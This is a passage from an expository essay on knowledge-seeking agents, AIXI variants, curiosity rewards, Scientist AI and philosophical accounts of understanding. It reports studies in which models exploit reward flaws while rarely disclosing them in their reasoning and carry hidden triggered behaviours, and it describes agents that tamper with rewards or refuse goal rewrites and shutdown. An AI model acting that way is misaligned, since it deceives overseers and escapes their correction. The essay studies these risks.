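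Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI if it meets a technical condition, which they conjecture holds except in exotic cases. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) disprove the conjecture by constructing a computable environment and a set of starting weights for which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never reaches the best behaviour. Their construction builds on "dogmatic" beliefs, which discourage an agent from ever trying the actions that would prove the beliefs wrong, so a self-model can lock in poor behaviour unless the agent also tests it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes making Self-AIXI sometimes act at random, which provably brings its performance close to the best possible.

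Self-prediction brings back the problem that AIXI is missing from its own list of environments. One mathematical solution is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including those that consult the device, and answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. Wyeth and Hutter explain that the oracle puts AIXI on the same level of computability as the worlds it considers, so those worlds can include one that contains AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds Self-AIXI with such an oracle and suggests that this agent resembles human planning, since people make plans without knowing which ones they will follow. These agents still need unlimited computing power.

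Wyeth and Hutter also examine the obvious shortcut of having AIXI predict its actions and observations together as one sequence. They prove that this agent can fail to learn an extremely simple world, in which each reward copies the agent's last action. But the failure requires a specially chosen sequence of actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever produce it.

Meulemans and colleagues show that self-knowledge can help an agent cooperate with others like itself. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, each player might get a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. An agent that treats its copy's move as independent of its own will defect and get 1. An agent that predicts its own actions as part of the world can use its choice as evidence of what the copy will do. It expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from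 defecting, so it cooperates. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's.

### Can language models describe themselves?

Language models are trained on a lot of text about computers and AI, so they can correctly say that they run on hardware that someone could switch off. It is harder to tell whether a model knows anything about its own states and habits that it didn't learn from such text.

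Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models into new habits and then asked about them. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in which it always took the riskier gamble. The training data never described this behaviour, but afterwards the model described itself as inclined to take risks. Models trained to make cautious choices gave the opposite description, so the training had not simply made models call themselves bold. A model trained to write insecure code similarly reported that its code was insecure. Models with a hidden habit that appeared only in response to a trigger could sometimes correctly report having one, but by default they couldn't name the trigger. All these models learned by imitating examples, so the study doesn't show how reward affects self-knowledge.

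In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether language models are aware of their passing internal states. He recorded the pattern of internal activity for a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when he had injected nothing. Lindsey also checked that the injections didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

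In another of his tests, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to say it had meant the word and to invent a reason for it. This suggests that the model relies on some record of its earlier activity, and that anyone who can alter the record can mislead it, much as Orseau feared for agents with editable memories.

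Models that had only learned to predict text did no better than chance at detecting injected concepts, because they often reported one when none had been injected. Later training therefore seems to help, but it combines imitation with reward, so we can't tell from this comparison whether reward in particular helps.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of reward more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Rewarding a model for correct answers to hard problems at first made it mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions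 and 20% on another.

The researchers also trained models in environments with an exploitable flaw in the reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these environments they mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases. A model may know why it gave an answer and leave the reason out, so these figures measure disclosure better than self-knowledge. The reward depended only on the final answer, so an accurate account of how the model reached it did not increase the reward.

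## Would an agent rewarded for knowledge escape the problem?

If a reward for correct answers gives an agent no reason to understand anything else, an obvious remedy is to reward it for learning. Ring and Orseau's fourth agent, the knowledge-seeking agent, is the purest example. Its only goal is to explore its world completely, so it has no task and needs no teacher. Orseau calls it a model of intelligence halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by simplicity but takes no actions.

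Its utility after a history $h$ is

$$u(h) = -\rho(h), \qquad \rho(h) = \sum_{q \in Q_h} \rho(q)$$

where $Q_h$ is the set of environments still consistent with the history and $\rho(q)$ is the weight the agent gave environment $q$ at the start. The agent does better the more weight it eliminates. In Ring and Orseau's version, only the utility at one fixed distance in the future counts, so the agent will accept a dull stretch now if it will know more later.

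Suppose the cleaning robot starts with eight possible layouts of the flat, each with a weight of 1/8. Looking through the kitchen door will show it one of four views, and each view fits two layouts. The two layouts that remain will have a total weight of 1/4, which gives a utility of −0.25. The wall looks the same in all eight layouts, so staring at it would leave the utility at −1, and the robot goes to the door instead.

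### Why it doesn't live in the delusion box

The delusion box lets the robot show itself anything it likes, but an image it chose itself doesn't rule out any environments. Suppose, as before, that the environments containing a box have a total weight of $2^{-20}$ and the true one has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. If the robot has found the box and shows itself a blank screen, the remaining weight can never fall below $2^{-20}$, because the blank screen is consistent with every environment containing a box. If it watches the flat instead, it can keep eliminating environments until the remaining weight approaches $2^{-1000}$. The prediction-seeking agent prefers the box because it tries to avoid surprises, which the knowledge-seeking agent looks for.

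Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent won't use the box constantly. It may well try the box, since how the box works is also worth knowing. Their argument covers an agent that already knows its true environment when it plans, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

Orseau gave Muehlhauser a simpler reason. Rewards are easy to fake, but an agent can't put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would put there. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial aim with this property, though he wasn't completely sure. He added that such an agent has no conflict between exploring and exploiting what it knows, and that its epistemic and instrumental rationality become the same thing.

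This reasoning is strongest for an agent with unlimited computing power, because it knows the output of any program it writes. A real robot could program the box to display the digits of a very long calculation and be surprised by each one. It would learn, but only about arithmetic, and it could miss a flood in the kitchen while doing so.

The knowledge-seeking agent also differs from the reward seeker that ends up caring only about survival. It has to protect its code, since a broken program can't choose informative actions. But it also has to keep exploring the world, because the box can't give it an endless supply of utility. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the most suitable design for a general artificial intelligence, though they concede that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous".

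### The television tuned to static

In the interview, Orseau says the first version works properly only in worlds without chance. In a world with chance, it may treat noise as information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He says one could well consider this a form of self-delusion.

The fault follows from the utility function. If every environment is a program with a fixed output, then each frame of static rules out all the programs that would have produced a different frame. The static never ends, so the agent keeps ruling out programs, which its utility function counts as fast learning.

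Aslanides demonstrated this in a small grid world. A tile next to the agent's starting position produces random observations, drawn from so many possibilities that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring. Two agents that seek improbable observations stop there and watch the tile incessantly. With 1,024 equally likely patterns, for example, each observation of the tile would carry 10 bits of surprise, while discovering which of four equally likely rooms lies behind a door would carry only 2.

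### Counting changes in belief

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the fault by changing what the agent counts. The new agent allows for worlds that involve chance, and its utility is how far an observation moves its beliefs about which world it is in. If $w(\nu \mid h)$ is the probability it gives to world $\nu$ before the observation and $w(\nu \mid h')$ the probability afterwards, the information gained is

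$$\text{IG} = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h')\,\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

Two coins show the difference. The robot knows that the first coin is fair. The second is biased and lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and the robot considers these equally likely. It therefore gives heads a probability of 0.5 for each coin, so the first flip of either carries 1 bit of surprise.

The fair coin can't change the robot's beliefs, so flipping it gains no information. If the second coin lands heads, the probability that its bias is 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the gain is

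$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits.}$$

Tails gives the same figure. The other 0.72 bits of surprise come from chance and would remain even if the robot knew the bias exactly.

Adding a third coin, which the robot knows has two heads, brings in the agent that aims to predict correctly.

| Coin | Surprise from the first flip | Expected information from the first flip | Correct predictions in the long run |
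|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 bit | 0 | 50% |
| Biased, direction unknown | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 80% |
| Two heads | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A robot rewarded for correct prediction will flip the two-headed coin forever. A robot that seeks surprise and looks only one flip ahead is at first indifferent between the other two coins. But once the biased coin has landed heads, the robot gives heads a probability of 0.68 on the next flip, so it expects about 0.90 bits of surprise. The fair coin still offers 1 bit, so the robot switches to it and never learns the bias. Only the robot rewarded for changes in its beliefs keeps flipping the biased coin. It expects to gain about 0.18 bits from the second flip and less, on average, from later flips as it becomes surer. Its expected total gain is at most 1 bit because there are only two possibilities to tell apart.

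Orseau warns of a similar mistake in defining knowledge. If knowledge meant being able to predict all one's possible futures, an agent could gain it by jumping into a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does. The 2013 agent gives such a jump no value, because it values what it will learn and there is nothing to learn in the trap.

### What the proofs cover

Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent does not treat noise as information, that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, an ability AIXI lacks. Unlike the robot parked on its glossy tile, a knowledge-seeking robot would eventually be able to predict what it would find in the next room.

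*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares the two versions. In worlds without chance, both come to do as well as possible by their own measures, but only the information-seeking version also learns about the actions it doesn't take. No ordinary computer can run either agent exactly, but a program could produce successive guesses that eventually settle on a nearly optimal action, although nobody watching would know when they had settled.

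All this assumes that the true world is among those the agent considers. The agent's measure also counts any change in its beliefs, even one that makes them less accurate. Suppose the biased coin really does favour heads. One flip in five will still land tails, and the robot's confidence in the truth will then fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The formula gives 0.28 bits for this, the same as if its confidence had risen by that amount. Misleading evidence is rarer than good evidence, so continued flipping will correct the mistake, but the agent gets utility for both the mistake and the correction.

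The same measure can improve an ordinary reward maximiser. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq that usually takes the action it expects to bring the most reward but sometimes explores to learn. It considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to gain as much information as possible. The probability of following an expedition rises with the information it is expected to yield, up to 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for two steps and 1/36 for three. With suitable starting beliefs, the total information Inq can gain is finite, so it explores less and less.

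Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's expected reward approaches the best possible in every computable world, as long as Inq does not become ever more far-sighted. AIXI has no such guarantee. An agent whose only goal is reward therefore does better in the long run if it sometimes acts as though its goal were knowledge. But "best possible" here means the best available from Inq's current situation, even if Inq has fallen into a trap while exploring.

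### Curiosity in trained agents

Engineers had tried to build curiosity into learning systems long before this theory. They needed it because many tasks give reward too rarely to learn from. A robot rewarded only for reaching the exit of a maze gets no guidance until it stumbles on the exit. The usual remedy is to add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent generates for itself, to the *extrinsic* one that comes from the task:

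$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t$$

where $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), early designs rewarded the agent for surprising observations, measured by the errors of its world model. Later ones rewarded *learning progress*, the rate at which those errors shrink.

The early designs have the same weakness as Orseau's first agent, and engineers call it the *noisy-TV problem*. A television may already be showing static, or the agent may hold the remote control and discover that pressing a button produces static. In both cases, the agent keeps earning reward because its predictions keep failing.

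Hou, An and Du (2025) still call the problem open in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Other methods try to separate the uncertainty that more data would remove from the uncertainty that will always remain. Hou and colleagues say that most of these methods need either strong assumptions about the world or a great deal of data, and that noise dominates exploration until they have that data. Their own method uses two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The intrinsic reward is the difference between the logarithms of the old error and the new one.

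Suppose the robot's error about the kitchen falls from 8 to 4 after an update, while its error about the television's static stays at 10. A reward for prediction error would favour the television, 10 to 4. With logarithms to base 2, the reward for progress is 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the television. A robot using this method will leave the television alone once the second network has learned how large the errors there usually are.

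Hou and colleagues report that, in noisy versions of an image task, a three-dimensional maze and Atari games, this reward settled faster than those of rival methods. Their agent also visited more of the maze and earned more extrinsic reward in the Atari games. They prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. This is weaker than their description of the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which suggests that a larger reward always means more learning. The proof also relies on the assumption that noise follows a bell curve of constant width, which may not be true of real static.

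Other recent results are consistent with this. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared a reward for information gain with one for novelty, meaning visits to rarely seen states. The information-gain reward led to more thorough exploration, both in agents that keep a simple table of states and in Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model with neural networks. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) proposes measuring learning progress from how a network's parameters change during training, without tracking its prediction errors.

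These experiments support the theory's distinction between surprise and learning, but they don't test Orseau's claim that knowledge can't be faked. His argument depends on an agent that remembers its whole history and calculates its utility from its own beliefs. By contrast, separate software calculates a trained agent's curiosity reward, so an agent that could reach that software could hijack the reward like any other. Even without that access, an agent could in principle earn reward for progress again and again by letting its model of the kitchen decay and then relearning it, because neural networks forget.

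### Is knowledge just another reward?

Aslanides points out that knowledge-seeking agents differ from AIXI only in the quantity they maximise. A defender of reward can therefore argue that comparing them gives no evidence against maximisation itself. If an agent that maximises information gain comes to understand its world, then some maximisers do understand, and what matters is choosing the right quantity to maximise.

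This objection is largely right, and it narrows the original argument. Maximising a quantity does not prevent understanding. But the objection implies that maximising just any reward is not enough, because whether the agent comes to understand its world depends on which quantity somebody chose. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up whatever reward each environment supplies, and very few of those environments give reward for gaining information. A knowledge-seeking agent would score badly in most of the others, because once it had learned where the reward was, it would investigate something else instead of collecting it.

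Information gain also differs in kind from a reward signal. A reward signal comes from outside the agent, so the agent can benefit by tampering with it on the way. Information gain is a relation between the agent's earlier and later beliefs, and the agent can't raise it by changing a sensor unless the change teaches it something. Someone could still call it a reward, but it lacks the external signal that makes hijacking worthwhile.

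Aiming at knowledge doesn't make an agent harmless, either. A robot that wants to know everything about a flat might take the boiler apart, and it would have the same reason as any other agent to stop people from switching it off. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that curiosity also leads to power-seeking directly, even where power brings no extra reward. They use *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. A robot that can reliably reach any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and one locked in a cupboard has none.

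Hayashi and Takahashi's case is weaker than the general worry because it rests on theory without experiments and treats empowerment and curiosity as nearly the same drive. An agent can have either one without the other. The robot gains information but no control when someone else flips the biased coin, and it has control but nothing to learn at a panel of eight familiar switches. The derivation also has a gap. It writes empowerment as the sum of two terms, one measuring how closely an agent's prediction of its own behaviour matches the best policy and the other measuring its control over the future. Hayashi and Takahashi show that learning improves the first term and infer that it maximises the sum, but nothing in that step makes the agent move to places where it has more control.

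### Scientist AI

Another response is to keep the learning and remove the choice of actions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) with colleagues including Michael Cohen, who also devised the magic-screen thought experiment. Their "Scientist AI" combines a world model, which produces theories that explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both work with explicit probabilities, so the system can remain unsure between theories instead of committing to one.

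A Scientist AI is meant to explain what people write without imitating or pleasing them. Suppose the training data include a cleaner's report that the kitchen is spotless. A system trained to imitate people learns to produce such reports. A Scientist AI would have to explain why the cleaner wrote it, which could be because the kitchen was spotless or because the cleaner wanted to go home. Bengio and colleagues hope that scientists could use the system in their research, and that it could act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating whether a proposed action would cause harm.

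The design gives the system no way to operate the delusion box. The prediction-seeking agent blinds itself because it can choose what it will have to predict, but a system that learns from a fixed collection of data can't make that data easier to predict. This protection weakens if the system's answers affect what it learns from later. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers who read the prediction may withdraw their money and make the bank fail. Training that rewarded the system for such successes could teach it to prefer self-fulfilling predictions, so the designers have to keep the effects of its answers out of its training.

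Critics can also object that the separation between explaining and acting is easy to undo. Anyone could ask the system which action is most likely to achieve some goal, take that action, and ask again. Together, the person and the system would form an agent, though its goal would come from the person. A guardrail built from the same system is similarly limited because it helps only if someone obeys it.

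A different criticism is that a system that never acts will understand less. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will tend to outperform passive systems even at learning, because choosing which data to collect is a kind of action. Sutton's view that intelligence comes from learning the consequences of one's own actions raises the same doubt. A system that only reads the records can't tell whether the hall light turns on the heating, but the robot could find out by flipping a switch.

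A Scientist AI could still report that the records don't settle the question, calculate that flipping the switch would, and leave a person to flip it. In the coin example, it would recommend the biased coin for the same reason that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's agent would flip it. This is slower, because a person has to approve and perform each experiment. The delay matters more when people have collected less of the relevant evidence, and for many scientific questions they haven't collected it yet.

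The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, not a finished system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in the same year to develop the idea. The theory of knowledge-seeking agents assumes away the plan's hardest technical problem. Those agents begin by considering every computable world and update their probabilities perfectly. A neural network has to approximate both steps, and it can be confidently wrong about a question when its training data contain too little to correct it.

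## What would genuine understanding require?

A Scientist AI is supposed to both explain and predict its data, which assumes that a system could do one without the other. Philosophers who study understanding mostly share that assumption, but they disagree about what understanding requires beyond correct prediction, and about how much of what a person understands has to be true.

### Knowing about the tides

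Four people might know something about the tides in different ways:

- A harbour master *predicts* them. He reads the time of high water from a printed table and is right to within minutes, but he has no idea why the water rises.
- A child *knows the cause*. Her teacher has told her that the moon's gravity is responsible, and she can't add anything to that.
- A student can *explain* them. The moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, which stretches the oceans into two bulges. The Earth turns through both in about a day, so most coasts have two high tides.
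- An astronomer can *use what she knows in a new case*. The stretching force weakens with the cube of the distance, so if the moon were half as far away, the force would be 2³ = 8 times as strong.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks the child should still be curious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes his view that someone who learns only that the moon causes the tides will keep asking questions until she sees how it does so.

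Kareem Khalifa thinks understanding is just knowledge of a correct explanation, so the student already has it. He accepts that abilities are involved, but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists use the same ones whenever they test an explanation against its rivals. Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt think the astronomer's ability is central to understanding. On their view, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one he has never seen. Alison Hills calls this sort of ability "cognitive control". Someone might accept on a friend's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a vague idea of how the two claims are connected. Hills would say this person doesn't understand why giving is right until they can draw further conclusions from the connection.

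The philosopher Stephen Grimm (not the Grimm who worked on value equivalence) argues in *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014) that to understand something is to grasp causal relationships in the world, rather than a set of statements about them. Someone who grasps these relationships can anticipate how changing one thing will alter the others. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, agrees that having a correct explanation isn't enough, and proposes that grasping one depends on being able to recognise instances of the things it mentions. A student who can recite the sentence about bulges but couldn't recognise anything being stretched would not have grasped it.

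These philosophers also disagree about whether understanding something requires being able to put it into words. Linda Zagzebski links understanding to the ability to give reasons, while Grimm thinks people can understand things they can't articulate. Either way, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how pedals drive a bicycle but are badly mistaken, and de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

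Philosophers disagree about whether someone can understand something by luck. Suppose faulty wiring burned down a house, nearly every source blames something else, and the owner happens to consult the only one that is right. Pritchard and Hills say that she understands why it burned down, although she is too lucky to know why. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can undermine it too. A reward maximiser whose reward happens to depend on accuracy resembles the lucky owner, since a slightly different reward might have led it to a false picture. Pritchard and Hills could still credit it with understanding, so requiring accuracy that doesn't depend on reward is stricter than their view.

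### Must it be true in every part?

If understanding required every belief to be true, an expert with one mistaken belief about a minor detail would not understand her own field. At the other extreme, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a view, close to Zagzebski's, that none of the beliefs need to be true. Zagzebski's example is the rule that objects falling in a vacuum speed up by 32 feet per second every second. The rule is strictly false because it ignores the gravity of everything except the Earth, but for most purposes it gives people more understanding than the much more complicated truth.

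That view is too broad, because it would count a coherent drug-induced delusion as an understanding of events it had no connection with. It also implies that a student makes no sense when she says she thought she understood a subject until she saw her grade.

Elgin defends the more careful position that even a central belief can be false and still be part of some degree of understanding. A seven-year-old who thinks people descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, although biologists would say people and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape. Copernicus thought the Earth travels round the sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and later physicists gave up the idea of absolute motion that both men relied on. Elgin says that each step improved understanding of the planets, and that nobody claims to have reached the final truth about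 them.

Pritchard replies that scientists can use a falsehood without believing it. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they exerted no long-range forces on one another. A physicist who uses the law knowing this is false has no false belief, and would understand gases less well if she took it literally. This reply works for the gas law but not for Copernicus, who believed in his circles. A better answer is that Copernicus understood the planets as far as he was right. He was right that the Earth goes round the sun, which explains why the other planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. Elgin can object that we can separate the true part of his theory from the false part only with hindsight, since Copernicus needed both to predict anything.

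On Strevens's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, such simplifications help by showing what makes no real difference to the behaviour being explained. Setting the long-range forces to zero, for example, shows that they make no real difference to the doubling of a gas's pressure when its volume halves. A value-equivalent world model looks similar, because its errors are harmless too. But the physicist knows which part of the law is false, and that it will matter when the gas is close to turning liquid. The cleaning robot that has the odds for its worn wheel backwards doesn't distinguish that error from the rest of its model, so when its owner's wishes change, it can't tell that this part is no longer safe to use. Understanding can therefore include false parts, but an agent understands more if it can tell which parts they are.

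### Change only the reward

Each of these accounts is hard to apply to a machine directly, but together they suggest four tests.

An agent that understands the world should hold the same beliefs whatever it is rewarded for. Suppose two copies of the cleaning robot have seen the same camera images, which make it 70% likely that there is a puddle by the sink. The owner rewards one copy for reporting good news and the other for reporting bad news. Both should still give the puddle a probability of 70%, whatever they tell the owner. Their other behaviour can reveal this belief. If the copy rewarded for good news reports a dry floor but takes a longer route to avoid the puddle, the reward has changed its report but not its belief.

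The test can go wrong when the choice of reward is evidence about the world. If the owner suddenly offers a reward for finding an earring in the hall, a sensible robot will conclude that one is probably there. The tester can avoid this by tossing a coin to choose the reward and making sure the robot knows the choice was random. The tester also has to compare the copies before they gather new evidence, because a robot rewarded for good news may stop looking at the sink.

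A more basic weakness is that stable beliefs can be false. A robot that never stopped believing the flat had no kitchen would pass, even if the flat had one.

### Give it a new goal

The mechanic can deal with an unfamiliar engine, so we might test whether an agent can use what it knows to pursue goals it never trained on. Suppose the robot can reach the bathroom through either the kitchen or the hall, and has always gone through the kitchen because there is more dust there. One day, a baby is asleep in the kitchen, and the owner asks the robot to get to the bathroom quietly. If the robot has learned how the rooms connect, it can switch to the hall at once, but if it has learned only which way to turn for the most reward, it will still go through the kitchen and wake the baby.

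The result depends on which goals the tester thinks of. Errands around the flat would never reveal that the robot is wrong about the television. The theorems about world models assume competence at a great many goals, but a tester can try only a few. It may also be hard to find a goal that is new to the system. If a language model was trained on millions of documents, one of them may contain the answer to the tester's puzzle.

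Failure is ambiguous too. Someone can understand perfectly well how swimmers stay afloat and still sink.

### Interfere with something

Grimm's account suggests asking the agent what will happen if someone changes one part of the world. The robot has noticed that the kitchen floor is often wet when the thermometer on the windowsill gives a low reading. Both come from an open window, which lets in cold air and rain. Suppose the facts are these:

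| Window | Share of days | Chance of a low reading | Chance of a wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Closed | 80% | 10% | 5% |

If the reading and the wet floor are connected only through the window, the robot can work out how likely a wet floor is on a day when it *sees* a low reading:

$$P(\text{wet} \mid \text{low}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.57$$

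Now the owner puts the thermometer in the fridge. The reading drops, but this tells the robot nothing about the window, so the chance of a wet floor is what it would be on any day:

$$P(\text{wet} \mid \text{someone forces a low reading}) = 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.20$$

A robot that has learned only correlations will still estimate the chance at 57%, while one that has learned causal dependencies will estimate 20% and predict that shutting the window would lower the chance to 5%.

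An agent could pass by memorising the results of many such changes without knowing why any of them happen. The philosopher Bradford Skow describes someone who knows that a strip of litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid. That person could predict the next strip's colour, but Skow denies that they understand why the first one turned red, because they don't know how acid changes the colour. Grimm thinks this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few know the chemistry. The disagreement is partly about degree, since someone who knows the chemistry can also predict what would happen if they chilled the onion or wore goggles.

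Some things are also impossible to change. Nobody can move the moon to check the astronomer's answer, so a tester has to judge the answer by a theory that has passed other tests.

### Ask it about itself

An agent that understands itself should be able to predict its own behaviour. Suppose the tester asks the robot how often it will stop on the glossy tile during its next ten trips. If it answers "twice" but stops nine times, it has predicted its own behaviour badly, even though it may know every part of the flat.

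A robot can easily pass this test without understanding. One that never leaves its dock can predict its behaviour perfectly. A more capable robot could make its forecast of two stops come true by counting its stops and driving past the tile after the second. The tester can prevent this by questioning one copy of the robot and watching another that hasn't heard the question. Even then, a correct forecast may show only that the robot remembers how often it stopped before, not that it knows shine causes its sensor to misread the tile.

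A self-prediction test also measures something separate from the rest of understanding. A geologist can understand volcanoes and still be bad at predicting how much she will eat. Failing the test counts against an agent's understanding of itself, but it counts against the agent's understanding of the world only where its own behaviour is part of what it needs to predict.

### Does understanding include caring about the right things?

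A robot could pass all four tests and use what it knows for any purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this possibility in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI whose only aim is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. Many people feel that this AI must be missing something, because anyone who really knew what happiness is like would choose it over cubes.

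Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI is working out which actions lead to the most cubes, and it gets this right. It isn't trying to work out what it should do, so it isn't making a mistake about that. It can know everything about happiness, including that happiness is not a cube, and it can understand and rewrite itself completely. But it would refuse a rewrite that made it pursue happiness, for the same reason that Hibbard refuses methamphetamine.

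The example illustrates Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports it by imagining an alien who pays people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same calculations. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower thesis. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible, with AIXI as a theoretical example, and that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals.

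The alien's offer shows that knowing how to make paperclips is useful to anyone who wants them, for whatever reason. But the people who accept the offer grew up wanting food, company and much more, so their example doesn't show that a mind could have become intelligent while wanting only paperclips.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how machines form concepts, writes in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which goals can be inserted, and that human intelligence is tied to people's values, their sense of self and their culture. She thinks it much more likely that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through its own upbringing. She also notes that most people who worry about Bostrom's scenario define intelligence as choosing actions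 that achieve one's objectives, as Legg and Hutter roughly do. This definition makes intelligence and goals separable from the start.

The best reply to Mitchell is that evidence about people shows how one kind of mind develops, while the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. A machine could develop its goals through an upbringing and still end up with strange ones. There is also some evidence that preferences can change without a new upbringing. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o prefer riskier or safer gambles by training it on a narrow set of choices. Mitchell could answer that GPT-4o had first absorbed an enormous amount of human writing, the nearest thing a machine has had to a culture. A small change in a model's taste for risk is also very different from a superintelligence that cares only about cubes. Her argument gives a reason to doubt that anyone could build the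 cube maximiser by adding a goal to a ready-made intellect, but it doesn't show that the finished machine would have misunderstood anything.

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, makes that stronger claim. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, says that the inability to grasp another being's point of view is "an epistemic limitation" as well as a moral failing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

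1. How pain feels to the creature that has it is an objective feature of the world.
2. An agent that can't represent this feature has an incomplete picture of the world.
3. Representing it fully means feeling something like it. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia, for example, may feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get hurt.
4. An agent that felt others' pain as its own could not go around wantonly hurting them.
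5. So an agent with a complete understanding would care about others.

The first three steps have respectable support, since some philosophers hold that certain facts are available only from a first-person point of view. A psychologist might chart every connection between Abraham Lincoln's hopes, fears and beliefs and still not know what it was like to be Lincoln. A defender of the cube maximiser can reply that the psychologist could predict everything Lincoln would say and do. If so, it is unclear what knowledge the psychologist lacks. Pearce would say that the psychologist lacks the experience itself. Someone who accepts this can conclude that the cube maximiser is ignorant of something even though none of its beliefs is false, and that none of the four tests would detect this.

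The fourth step is much weaker. Someone who feels pain at the sight of an injury can help the victim or look away. A cube maximiser that started to feel human pain would have a reason to remove whatever was causing it, especially if the pain interfered with making cubes. Pearce accepts that mirror-touch synaesthetes can behave badly, but attributes this to limits in their understanding that a superintelligence would not have. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it counts any failure to care as a failure to understand.

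Critics also object that Pearce's argument proves too much. If anyone who fully understood happiness had to pursue it, then anyone who fully understood a creature with a passion for cubes would have to make cubes. Pearce's best answer is to accept part of the objection. If the creature suffered without cubes, an agent that understood it would want to relieve the suffering, and would make cubes only as a way of doing that. This keeps his position consistent, but it still relies on the fourth step.

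Pearce also says that intelligence includes knowing what matters, and admits that what matters is "hugely contentious". Knowing what matters could mean knowing what is relevant to a question or knowing what is worth wanting. Understanding does require the first, since a historian who can't tell the causes of a war from the colour of the generals' horses doesn't understand the war. The cube maximiser meets this requirement because it can tell a titanium deposit from a passing cloud. It doesn't meet the second, but a further argument is needed to show that what is worth wanting is something to understand.

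### The experience machine

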